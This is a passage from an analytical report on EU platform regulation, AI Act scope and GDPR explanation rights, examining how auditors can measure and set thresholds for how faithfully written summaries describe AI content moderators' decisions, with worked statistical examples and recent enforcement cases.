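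One of the listed slurs refers to an ethnic minority whose members write 1 million posts a month and mention the slur in 2% of them, mostly to report or condemn abuse. Everyone else writes 50 million posts a month and uses the slur in 0.02% of them, mostly as an insult. The slur therefore appears in 20,000 posts from the minority and 10,000 from everyone else. If 60% of these posts in each group are short, the platform removes 12,000 from the minority and 6,000 from everyone else.

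Two thirds of the removed posts come from the minority the rule was supposed to protect. The moderator removes 1.2% of the minority's posts and 0.012% of everyone else's, a hundredfold difference. On average, a member of the minority who posts 100 times a month loses a little more than one post a month, while anyone else who posts as often loses about one every seven years.

Some members of the minority will probably stop writing about the abuse they receive. That is a foreseeable negative effect on freedom of expression and possibly on non-discrimination, both of which Article 34 covers. An auditor could verify every word of the summary without noticing this effect, because the summary contains no information about who writes which posts. The platform may not have that information either, since it usually doesn't record users' ethnicity. To detect the effect, it would have to use surveys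 or test samples, or ask organizations that represent the minority.

The same summary also leaves out how people react to the rule and how many people see each post. Once hateful users learn about the twenty-word limit, they can write longer posts. Article 34(2) requires platforms to analyze this kind of intentional manipulation, as well as the amplification of illegal content. A hateful post that scores 0.55 stays up whether ten people see it or the recommender system shows it to two million, and the summary would describe both cases the same way.

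Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures", with particular attention to their impact on fundamental rights. The Act's examples include changing moderation processes, testing and adapting algorithms, and improving documentation. The imaginary platform might decide to send short posts with slurs to the language model. A new summary could show that the rule had changed, if the auditor checked it. To show that the measure was effective, the platform would need evidence that removals of the minority's posts had fallen and that attacks on its members had not increased. A better summary might count as improved documentation, but it reduces the risk only if somebody uses it to change the system.

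### What the Commission examines

The Commission's recent cases suggest that it judges risk assessments by their substance. On 3 December 2026, it announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not properly assess how severe or likely this risk was, and that it paid too little attention to tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment.

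The Commission also found that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments, and that Meta had failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts created to post large numbers of scam advertisements. It wants Meta to base its assessments on the best available evidence about scammers' methods. Even a perfectly accurate account of how Meta's systems approve advertisements would not answer these objections, because it wouldn't show how often users see scams, how much money they lose or how scammers adapt.

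These findings are preliminary, and Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission may then adopt a final decision and impose a fine. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that a company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision. For now, the case is evidence of what the Commission looks for, but it doesn't establish that Meta broke the law.

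Two other cases from 2026 did end in final decisions on risk assessment, both against online marketplaces. In May the European Commission fined Temu €200 million. Its *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products. The Commission had an independent organization buy products from the site, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests.

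Temu has since had to plan a new assessment. In October the Commission accepted the plan, under which the company will use "reliable metrics" and examine the limits of its content moderation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). In November the Commission also criticized Temu's mitigation measures, including a weak content moderation system, in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. This second set of findings is still preliminary.

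The decision against AliExpress is the most relevant to behavioral summaries. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the fine in July for failures of both assessment and mitigation. According to *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, the company overestimated how well its system detected and removed illegal products. The company's only quantitative indicator did not adequately measure whether moderation kept those products from appearing or reappearing.

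AliExpress also had a policy of penalizing sellers of illegal products, but did not apply it properly, and sanctioned shops stayed active. The written policy would have misled an auditor who took it as a summary of enforcement. Even an accurate summary of which checks applied to each category would not have revealed how many dangerous products got through, because sellers could avoid strict checks by listing products in the wrong category. AliExpress said it planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

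The Commission has raised similar objections to social media companies, although a test purchase of a charger has no exact equivalent for hate speech. According to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), the Commission preliminarily found Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because the company had not adequately considered outside evidence about how many of them use its services. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok had inadequately assessed how its recommender system can lead users into harmful sequences of similar videos.

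Counting a moderator's actions doesn't measure the risk that remains. In its 2026 risk assessment, TikTok reported that it had labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it was unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. Without an estimate of the total, a reader can't tell whether TikTok labeled nearly all such videos or only a small share.

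### The duties compared

The table assumes that the auditor has already found the summary to be accurate for the audited period.

| Duty | What it asks of the platform | Value of a behavioral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | Explain moderation policies, procedures and tools in the public terms | Suffices for the automated part, if published in plain language |
| Article 14(4) | Enforce restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately | Helps, mainly by exposing breaches |
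| Article 15(1)(e), description | Describe automated moderation, its purposes and its safeguards | Suffices, if it covers all three |
| Article 15(1)(e), figures | Report indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error | Beside the point |
| Article 17 | Give specific reasons for each restriction | Helps to check the reasons, but cannot replace them |
| Article 40(3) | Explain design, logic, functioning and testing to regulators on request | Helps with logic and functioning; design and testing need other records |
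| Article 42(2) | Break down accuracy by official EU language | Beside the point, though it may help to explain differences |
| Article 34 | Assess systemic risks to people and society | Helps as one input |
| Article 35 | Adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures | Helps to show that a rule changed, but not that harm fell |

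## Do the AI Act and data protection law ask for more?

Neither law sets a number for how closely a behavioral summary must match an AI moderator. The AI Act requires detailed records and tests for high-risk AI systems, but content moderation is not on its list of high-risk uses. Data protection law gives some users a right to a true explanation of an automated decision. An auditor could borrow some of the terms a 2025 judgment uses to describe that explanation.

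### Content moderation is not a listed high-risk use

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, and justice and democratic processes. It does not mention content moderation. Article 6(1) also treats certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and their safety components as high-risk, but social networks are not among these products.

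A few entries come close to covering moderators. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. A moderator that removes posts with a false polling date may affect turnout, but the platform intends it to enforce a rule. If a platform tuned its moderator to suppress one party's posts, point 8(b) would probably apply. A moderator that inferred emotions from users' faces could count as an emotion recognition system, which is also on the list. Point 8(a) extends to some systems that help apply the law in alternative dispute resolution. An AI tool used by an out-of-court dispute body might therefore be high-risk even though the moderator whose decisions it reviews is not.

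The European Commission consulted on how to interpret these categories in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Guidelines can clarify borderline cases but cannot add a use to the list.

The imaginary platform therefore doesn't have to prepare high-risk documentation for its hate-speech moderator. Its users also have no claim under Article 86 of the AI Act, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

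### What the platform would have to document if the use were high-risk

Suppose a recruitment company trains the same kind of classifier to score job applications and reject any below 0.60. This system is high-risk, even though the technology is the same, because filtering job applications is on the AI Act's list.

Under Article 11, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the technical documentation must "demonstrate" that the system complies and let authorities assess its compliance. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices, the origin and labeling of the training data, the arrangements for human oversight, and the test procedures and results, with dated and signed test reports. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 13 requires instructions that allow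 the companies using the system to interpret its output. According to INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems*, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the relevant metrics in the accompanying documentation.

A behavioral summary would cover the general logic and could form part of the instructions, but it couldn't replace the logs, test reports or accuracy figures. Even for high-risk systems, the summary would be a few pages of a much larger file. That file would be useful to an auditor mainly because the auditor could check the summary against the test reports and logs.

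Article 15 of the AI Act also concerns the accuracy of a system, not the fidelity of a summary, and it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining that level. The article would therefore be hard to turn into a standard for summaries.

### When the rules apply

The Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. Its recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

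| AI Act rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before that date |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

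Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. So even the recruitment classifier could stay outside these rules for years. The postponement does not affect a content moderator, because the high-risk rules would not have covered it.

### The language model inside the moderator

The AI Act does regulate general-purpose models, such as the language model that handles the imaginary platform's middle range of posts. Under Article 53, the model's provider must keep technical documentation on its training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It also has duties on copyright and must publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source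 models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

An auditor could use some of the provider's documentation. If it shows that the model is weak in Estonian, for example, the auditor has a reason to test Estonian posts. But it describes the model before the platform gives it a hate-speech policy and puts it behind a classifier, so it doesn't cover how the platform's moderator treats quoted slurs. The classifier, which removed the nine-word post, does only one job, so it is not a general-purpose model and falls outside both articles.

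Providers may rely on codes of practice to show that they meet their duties, but according to the recitals to the Omnibus, these codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A platform that tells its auditor that its model's provider has signed the code therefore gives weak evidence about the model and almost none about the moderator.

### Recital 118 sends the question back to the platform audit

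According to *Recital 118* of the European Union's AI Act, AI systems and models embedded in very large platforms are subject to the Digital Services Act's risk-management framework. The AI Act's corresponding obligations "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover.

The two laws use "systemic risk" slightly differently. CMPF, a research center on media pluralism, points out that the AI Act defines the term and the Digital Services Act does not. The AI Act's definition concerns the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A language model that could help someone make a weapon might pose a risk outside the platform rules, but Article 34 of the Digital Services Act already covers the risk that a moderator wrongly removes lawful speech, so the exception would rarely matter for moderation.

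Managing risks under the Digital Services Act can count toward compliance with the AI Act, but nothing in the recital lets an auditor presume the reverse. Recital 32 of the Omnibus calls the platform's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing AI embedded in its service. AI Act authorities expect the audit to examine the moderator, so an auditor cannot rely on them having already done so.

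The AI Office can still investigate. The Omnibus makes it solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act against providers of AI systems built into very large platforms, and lets it order access to those systems and explanations of them. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined. But the office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, and under recital 32 that information can be used to enforce the Digital Services Act only if the company agrees, so platform auditors may not see it.

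### The right to an explanation

Data protection law comes closer to regulating the content of a summary. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask companies what they do with their personal data. For certain automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The leading judgment on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the credit agency said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

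The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, and that the system's complexity did not excuse the company from giving one. She had to be able to understand which of her personal data the company had used. The explanation also had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would do. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

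The Court also said that if the real profiling produced a different result from the one the agency reported to CK, the agency had to explain the difference and how it had obtained the real result.

On the imaginary platform, the user whose post called a slur disgusting is in a similar position. The written policy suggests that her post should have stayed up, but the moderator removed it. If the GDPR right applied to her, the platform could not satisfy it by sending her the policy, because the classifier never applied the policy. It would do better to tell her that an automated system scored her post 0.93 for hate speech, that the system removes every post scoring 0.90 or higher, and that a longer post with the same words would have scored 0.70 (an invented figure) and gone to a second check. An auditor could test the last claim by submitting the longer post.

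The Austrian judges had considered going further than the Court did. Their expert had proposed giving CK the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers. She could have used that list to check whether the explanation was true, but the Court did not make the list part of the required explanation. CK has a right to a true account, but the judgment gives her no standard method of verifying it.

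### Trade secrets

Companies often answer such requests by invoking trade secrets. The Court held that a company must give the information it claims is protected to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally excluded access that would reveal a trade secret, whereas the authority or court has to weigh the interests case by case.

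The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this approach to content moderation in April 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes how X gave a user its internal moderation notes on his account with large parts redacted. The judges read the full notes and rejected most of the redactions. X could not explain, for example, why showing this user the labels on his own content would help people evade its systems. The court let X withhold employees' names, as well as the exact times of automated actions, because bot operators could learn from the system's response speed. Answering parliamentary questions in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, Dutch state secretary for justice van Bruggen (2026) saw no new interpretation of the law in the ruling and concluded that grounds for refusal succeed only in exceptional circumstances.

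### Which moderation decisions fall under the right

The right to an explanation of the logic depends on Article 22 of the GDPR. In the version the Court applied, Article 22 covers decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Many moderation decisions meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet.

Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, reports that the Ghent Court of Appeal examined several sanctions against a politician on Facebook. The court found that removing his posts and attaching warnings did not affect him significantly enough, but that the shadowban did, because it reduced how many people saw his page and he needed that reach to spread political messages. Meta could show human involvement in only one of the sanctions.

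The Ghent court also found that Meta had wrongly removed a post about a terrorist attack, since Facebook's rules did not forbid showing violence to condemn it. The imaginary platform makes the same mistake. By the court's reasoning, the removal alone would not have triggered Article 22. The court still held the removals unlawful because Meta's privacy policy had not properly told users about automated decision-making.

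The case behind the X appeal began with a similar error. The district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) recounts that Danny Mekić shared a news article criticizing EU plans to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's detection system flagged the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X hid his account from searches for about five days without telling him. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the court ordered X to disclose the factors behind the automated decision under Articles 15(1)(h) and 22.

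X wrote in an e-mail that it had safeguards to avoid such restrictions when the author is a journalist or researcher. Its lawyers told the court that Mekić was a journalist writing a doctorate on automated decisions. The safeguards either failed or did not cover him, and it was impossible to tell which from the e-mail. The judges also held that information about someone's data must be concrete and should avoid words like "may" and "possibly". An auditor could sensibly apply the same rule to summaries, because "the system may restrict posts" is compatible with almost any behavior.

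The first condition is harder to apply when a person is involved. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in an earlier credit case, the EU court held that an automated score can be a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, Article 22 might still apply to a platform whose reviewer approves every removal the classifier recommends. The analogy is uncertain because the reviewer works for the platform, not a third party.

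On the imaginary platform, removing one nine-word post probably falls outside Article 22. If the system also suspended the user's account for six months, and she was a journalist who relied on the account for work, Article 22 would probably cover the suspension.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has drafted guidance on the overlap between data protection law and the Digital Services Act. Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025) reports that platforms searching for illegal content on their own initiative should have safeguards for accuracy and avoid automated decisions with legal effects. Responding to the consultation, EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the draft's emphasis on the error rates of machine-learning moderation. Neither that emphasis nor the AI Act's accuracy requirement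 sets a standard for how faithfully a summary must describe a moderator's behavior.

### What an auditor could borrow

The most useful standard is the Court's phrase "actually applied". An auditor could use it to judge whether a platform's explanation is misleading, although it is not a binding criterion for the yearly audit, which covers duties under the Digital Services Act.

The right to an explanation is stricter than fidelity in one respect. The imaginary platform's written policy agrees with 97% of its hate-speech removals, but a person is entitled to a true explanation even if her case is among the other 3%. The policy may also fail as an explanation for the 97%. The classifier removed those posts because they resembled hateful examples in its training data, so the policy matches the outcome without describing the procedure that produced it.

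The standard is looser in another respect. The Court requires a concise explanation, not the full algorithm, so it accepts that the explanation will leave things out. It did not say how much a company may omit before the explanation stops being true, so an auditor would have to set that limit and defend it in the audit report.

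## How is the fidelity of a summary measured, and how much is enough?

To measure the fidelity of a summary, an auditor takes a set of posts, looks up what the AI moderator did with each one, applies the summary to the same posts, and calculates the share that match:

fidelity = posts with the same decision ÷ all posts compared

The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on which posts the auditor includes. The auditor also has to settle what counts as the moderator's decision. A removal still counts if a human reviewer later restores the post. If the moderator can also label posts or refer them to a person, the summary has to predict those outcomes too.

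A computer can apply extracted rules to millions of posts, but people have to apply a prose summary, and they may interpret it differently. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) proposes that at least two people classify each post in an audit sample, that auditors measure how often they agree, and that a team of experts settles the disagreements. The same method would work for summaries. If two careful readers often disagree about what a summary predicts, the summary is too vague to have a definite fidelity.

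### How a summary can score 99% and miss a third of removals

In a hypothetical example, an AI moderator decides on 1,000,000 posts and removes 20,000. A summary of the moderator predicts 15,000 removals, and the moderator did remove 12,500 of those posts.

| | Moderator removed | Moderator left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary predicts removal | 12,500 | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| Summary predicts no removal | 7,500 | 977,500 | 985,000 |
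| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The summary and the moderator agree on 990,000 of 1,000,000 posts, so overall fidelity is 99%. But the summary reproduces only 12,500 of the moderator's 20,000 removals, so its fidelity on removals is 62.5%. One in six of the removals it predicts never happened.

The moderator leaves almost everything up, so even a useless summary, "the moderator removes nothing", would score 98%, one point below the 99%. An auditor should therefore compare every fidelity figure with the score of that useless summary, and report fidelity on removals separately.

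Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance matches. If the summary and the moderator removed posts independently at their current rates, they would still agree on 96.56% of posts. Kappa is the share of the gap between that figure and 100% that the summary closes, which is (0.99 − 0.9656) ÷ (1 − 0.9656), or about 0.71. The empty summary scores zero. Kappa is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which removals the summary missed.

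This problem also occurs in practice. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) describes a small language model trained to imitate a statistical model that recommends whether students should take advanced mathematics. The two agreed on 98.1% of 1,834 students. The original model advised only 34 of them against the course, and the imitation missed all 34 because it recommended the course to everyone. A rule that always recommends the course would have achieved the same score.

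### Differences between languages

Suppose 3,000 of the 20,000 removed posts are in one minority language, and the summary reproduces 600 of those removals. It reproduces 11,900 of the 17,000 removals in all other languages. Its fidelity on removals is then 62.5% overall, but only 20% in the minority language and 70% elsewhere.

Overall fidelity does not reveal the gap even when measured only on posts in the minority language. If speakers of that language wrote 100,000 of the posts and the summary predicted no false removals among them, it would still agree with the moderator on 97.6% of those posts.

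*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses two measures for such gaps. One is the largest distance between any group's fidelity and the average, here 42.5 percentage points. The other is the average difference in fidelity between groups, here 50 points. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found significant gaps between groups in several datasets and warns that average fidelity can mislead people who rely on it. One cause, according to research reviewed in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), is that minority groups are often underrepresented in the training data.

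### Fidelity, accuracy and the real reasons

If a moderator is usually right, a summary can get high fidelity just by describing the right decisions. An auditor can check whether the summary also captures the moderator's errors by measuring fidelity only on the cases the moderator got wrong. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with rules extracted from language-model classifiers. In 281 cases where a classifier contradicted the human label, the rules matched the classifier 66.2% of the time, so they had captured some of its errors as well as its correct decisions.

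Even a summary that predicts the moderator's mistakes may not explain them. A summary is causally faithful if it names the features that lead the moderator to its decision. Fidelity can't establish causal faithfulness, because two features often occur together and a summary may name the wrong one. To test for it, the auditor has to change one feature at a time, for example by submitting the same post at different lengths.

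*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) notes that a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one is still a different model. It describes research on "internal fidelity", which compares how much weight the two models give to each feature.

Matching a system's decisions doesn't guarantee matching its reasons, or vice versa. Gao and colleagues also ran their rules on signals that a small separate model estimated from the text, rather than on signals read from inside the classifier. Training this small model to match the classifier's decisions in addition to its signals raised average fidelity from 91.1% to 93.3%, but made the signal estimates less accurate. The leading reason given by Pan and colleagues' imitation matched the original's for about 81% of students, even though the imitation reproduced none of the 34 rare decisions.

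### Why equally good summaries can state different rules

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 posts that contain a listed slur and finds two rules that fit the moderator's decisions. Rule A is to remove such a post if it has fewer than twenty words. Rule B is to remove it if it has no quotation marks.

The rules usually make the same prediction because short posts rarely contain quotation marks and long ones often do. Both correctly predict that the moderator removes 700 short posts without quotation marks and leaves up 200 long posts with them. They make different predictions about the other 100 posts, and each rule correctly predicts 50 of those decisions. Each rule therefore has a fidelity of 95%.

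An auditor might draw opposite conclusions from the two rules. Rule A suggests that enforcement depends on post length, which is irrelevant, and this would count against the platform under Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act. Rule B looks like a crude attempt to apply the policy's exception for quoted slurs. To tell which rule the classifier follows, the auditor would have to submit pairs of posts that differ only in length or only in quotation marks, because more posts of the same kind would fit both rules. The auditor might find that the classifier responds to both features, or to neither.

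*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) explains that when data are noisy and samples limited, many different models can fit almost equally well, and each supports its own explanation. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error found. On a test of toxic comments, Gao and colleagues fitted a short logical rule and a weighted scorecard to the same classifier. The rule's fidelity was 89.5% and the scorecard's was 90.5%, so fidelity gave little reason to prefer either description.

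A platform that presents the best-fitting rule as "the" rule may therefore be overclaiming. It would be more honest to also publish the rules that fit nearly as well, or the results of experiments that exclude them.

### How many posts an auditor needs

If the summary is a set of rules that a computer can run, and the platform has kept every post and decision, the auditor can calculate fidelity on all 1,000,000 posts. If people have to apply the summary, the auditor needs a sample.

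The usual formula for sample size is n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E², where p is the expected share, E is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate the 62.5% within 2 percentage points, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.625 × 0.375 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,250 posts. Correcting for the limited number of removals would reduce this to roughly 2,020.

All 2,250 posts in the sample must be ones that the moderator removed. A random sample of 2,250 posts from the full million would contain only about 45 removals, and the margin of error would be 14 points. The auditor would learn only that fidelity on removals was probably between 48% and 77%. To get 2,250 removals by random sampling, the auditor would have to draw about 112,500 posts.

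Posts that are still online don't help, because none of them has been removed. Sekwenz and colleagues note that samples taken after moderation, unlike those taken before it, leave out content the platform has already filtered. They also cite research finding that about 2% of Twitter posts became unavailable each month. An auditor who starts work at the end of the year therefore needs the platform's stored copies.

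The solution is stratified sampling, which means dividing the posts into groups and sampling each one separately. The auditor would separate removed posts from those left up, then divide the removed posts by language. A simple random sample of 2,250 removals would include about 340 in the minority language, enough to estimate its 20% rate to within roughly 4 points. If the auditor instead draws 1,000 removals from that language and 1,250 from the others, the margin of error is about 2.5 points in each group.

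The auditor must then weight the results. The raw sample would contain 200 matches from the minority language and 875 from the others, or 47.8% of 2,250. That is too low because the sample deliberately overrepresents the minority language. Since the language accounts for 15% of all removals, the correct estimate is 0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 70% = 62.5%. Its margin of error is about 2.2 points, so the auditor loses almost no precision overall.

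The European Commission's audit regulation supports this approach. Article 12 requires representative samples that, where appropriate, take account of changes during the audited period and of concerns about groups such as minors and minorities. Recital 33 suggests sampling properly from the different groups of users that personalization creates, or stating and justifying the margin of error. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that if the auditor stratifies the sample into too many groups, some will be too small to interpret. Dividing it by the EU's 24 official languages and ten types of violation would already create 240 groups.

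### When the auditor finds no disagreements

Finding no disagreements in a sample doesn't prove that a summary is perfectly faithful. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of finding none in n posts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If an auditor finds no disagreements among 300 removed posts, the disagreement rate for removals is probably below 1%. With 60 posts, the limit is 5%.

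Auditors often use much smaller samples. Sekwenz and colleagues report that in the first round of audits, the accounting firm EY tested, for example, 25 items when there were more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. By the rule of three, 25 items with no exceptions only show that the error rate is below about 12%, and a sample of 40 with one exception gives nearly the same limit. This may be enough for a control that works the same way every time, such as a form that staff must complete, especially if the auditor has other evidence. But it is weak evidence that a summary accurately describes a classifier.

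Random samples of this size are even less informative when removals are rare. An auditor who checked 25 random posts against the claim that the moderator removes nothing would have a 60% chance of finding no disagreement.

### How fidelity decays

A fidelity figure applies to one version of the moderator and one mix of content. Gao and colleagues call their extracted rules "checkpoint-specific, distribution-bounded approximations". A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and the distribution is the range of content the researchers tested the rules on.

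Suppose engineers lower the removal threshold, and the moderator now removes 30,000 of the same million posts instead of 20,000. The old summary predicts only 1,000 of the 10,000 additional removals, so it now reproduces 13,500 of 30,000, and its fidelity on removals falls from 62.5% to 45%. Overall fidelity falls only from 99% to 98.2%, and an auditor who tracked only that figure might not notice the change.

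A policy change affects parts of the system at different speeds. If the imaginary platform adds an exception to its hate-speech policy, rules extracted from the language model's earlier decisions may become inaccurate the same day. The classifier does not change until engineers retrain it, and until then the new policy describes it even less accurately than the old one did.

Fidelity can also fall when nobody has changed the moderator or the summary. If a political crisis raises the minority language's share of removals from 15% to 40%, and the summary still reproduces 20% of removals in that language and 70% of the rest, its overall fidelity on removals drops to 50%. New slang or a new kind of spam could have the same effect.

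One measurement a year is therefore too few for a system that changes often. The auditor should sample each version of the moderator as a separate stratum. If fidelity was 90% for ten months and 30% for two, the average for the year is 80%, assuming the same number of posts each month, but fidelity was never 80% in any month. Under Article 8(7), the audit report must document any limited period in which the platform broke an obligation, so the auditor can't report only the annual average.

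To do this, the auditor needs a reliable record of changes. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) lists no changes to the audited systems and functionalities between August 2024 and June 2025. For a summary of an AI moderator, such an entry would have to cover retraining and changes to thresholds and instructions, as well as new features, and the auditor would want to check it against the version logs.

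### Does any rule set a minimum?

The AI Act, the GDPR and the audit regulation's provisions on methods and sampling set no figure for the fidelity of a summary. The auditor has to decide how much error to tolerate when setting the materiality threshold.

Auditors take their figures from their own methods. Sekwenz and colleagues found that EY's report on Snapchat set a materiality threshold of 95% and an error margin of 5%, and KPMG's report on AliExpress also used a 5% figure for exceptions in a sample. Deloitte relied on "tolerable" rates of deviation that depend partly on the auditor's judgment. None of these is a standard for behavioral summaries. The DSA Observatory considers the lack of clear guidance and shared expectations for auditors a growing problem.

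Some reports have no threshold. BDO applied none to X's duty to enforce its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, or to X's transparency reports, and reached a positive conclusion on both. It says it used no threshold because of the nature of the obligations. That makes sense for the duty to publish a contact address, because a platform either publishes one or doesn't. It is harder to understand for enforcement, because a large platform will always make some mistakes, and readers can't tell how many BDO would have accepted.

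A 5% threshold would also be ambiguous unless the auditor specified which error rate it applies to. In the example, the summary passes if the threshold applies to all posts, because it disagrees with the moderator on only 1% of them. The claim that the moderator removes nothing also passes, because it disagrees on only 2%. But the summary misses 37.5% of removals, so it fails if the threshold applies to removals alone. In its audit of Google Play (Google, 2025), EY acknowledges that different acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results.

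The platform may be the first to choose the measure, since auditors base their criteria on its benchmarks. Holznagel considers the disclosure of these benchmarks a useful feature of the first audit reports because it lets outsiders criticize the benchmarks. If an auditor finds that the platform complied by its own benchmark but considers the benchmark poor, the auditor can conclude "positive with comments" and explain the objection. Comments are not enough if the benchmark is so poor that the auditor can't tell whether the platform obeyed the law.

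A legal minimum of, say, 95% overall fidelity would do more harm than good, because an empty summary could meet it. A useful threshold would specify the type of decision, the groups and the period, and the auditor would compare that threshold with the lower end of the margin of error. Suppose the auditor requires 90% fidelity on removals and finds 92% in a sample of 200. The true figure could easily be 88%, so the summary doesn't pass. If the auditor finds 92% in a sample of 1,000, the lower end is just above 90%, so the summary passes.

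### Why the tolerable error depends on the duty

For the public explanation under Article 14(1), the kind of error matters more than the percentage. The summary in the example misses 7,500 removals. If these are scattered borderline cases, the explanation may still be fair to users, who need to know how moderation works and don't expect to predict every decision. If 5,000 of them come from an undisclosed filter that removes any post with a shortened link, the platform has left out one of its tools, which would be a material omission even if the filter caused only 2% of removals.

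Numbers in transparency reports deserve a much smaller tolerance for error than summaries do. Under Recital 23 of the audit regulation, which distinguishes obligations to make an effort from obligations to achieve a result, auditors are expected to check whether the reported data are complete and accurate. A platform can count its removals almost exactly, so a 5% error in the count needs an explanation. A 5% error in a summary might be quite good, because no short text could match every decision of a classifier.

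Under Article 14(4), the auditor should set the fidelity threshold for each language or group. A summary that reproduces 70% of removals in most languages may be good enough to guide tests there. If it reproduces only 20% in a minority language, the auditor knows too little about enforcement there to conclude that it is objective, and should examine the removals in that language directly.

Article 17 gives every affected user a right to specific reasons. If an auditor uses a summary to check 20,000 statements of reasons and accepts a 5% error rate, up to 1,000 users could have received a false explanation without changing the audit's conclusion. An auditor can't investigate every case and may have to accept some isolated errors, but should not accept a pattern, such as the same false reason in every case involving a quoted slur.

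For systemic risks, the tolerance for error should depend on the severity of the harm and the direction of the error. The 7,500 removals that the summary fails to predict mainly affect freedom of expression. The 2,500 posts that it wrongly lists as removed are still online. Those errors are probably tolerable if the posts advertise fake sunglasses, but even 25 credible threats of violence among them could be material, although they would change the summary's overall fidelity by only 0.0025 percentage points.

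## How closely do written policies, self-descriptions and extracted rules match real decisions?

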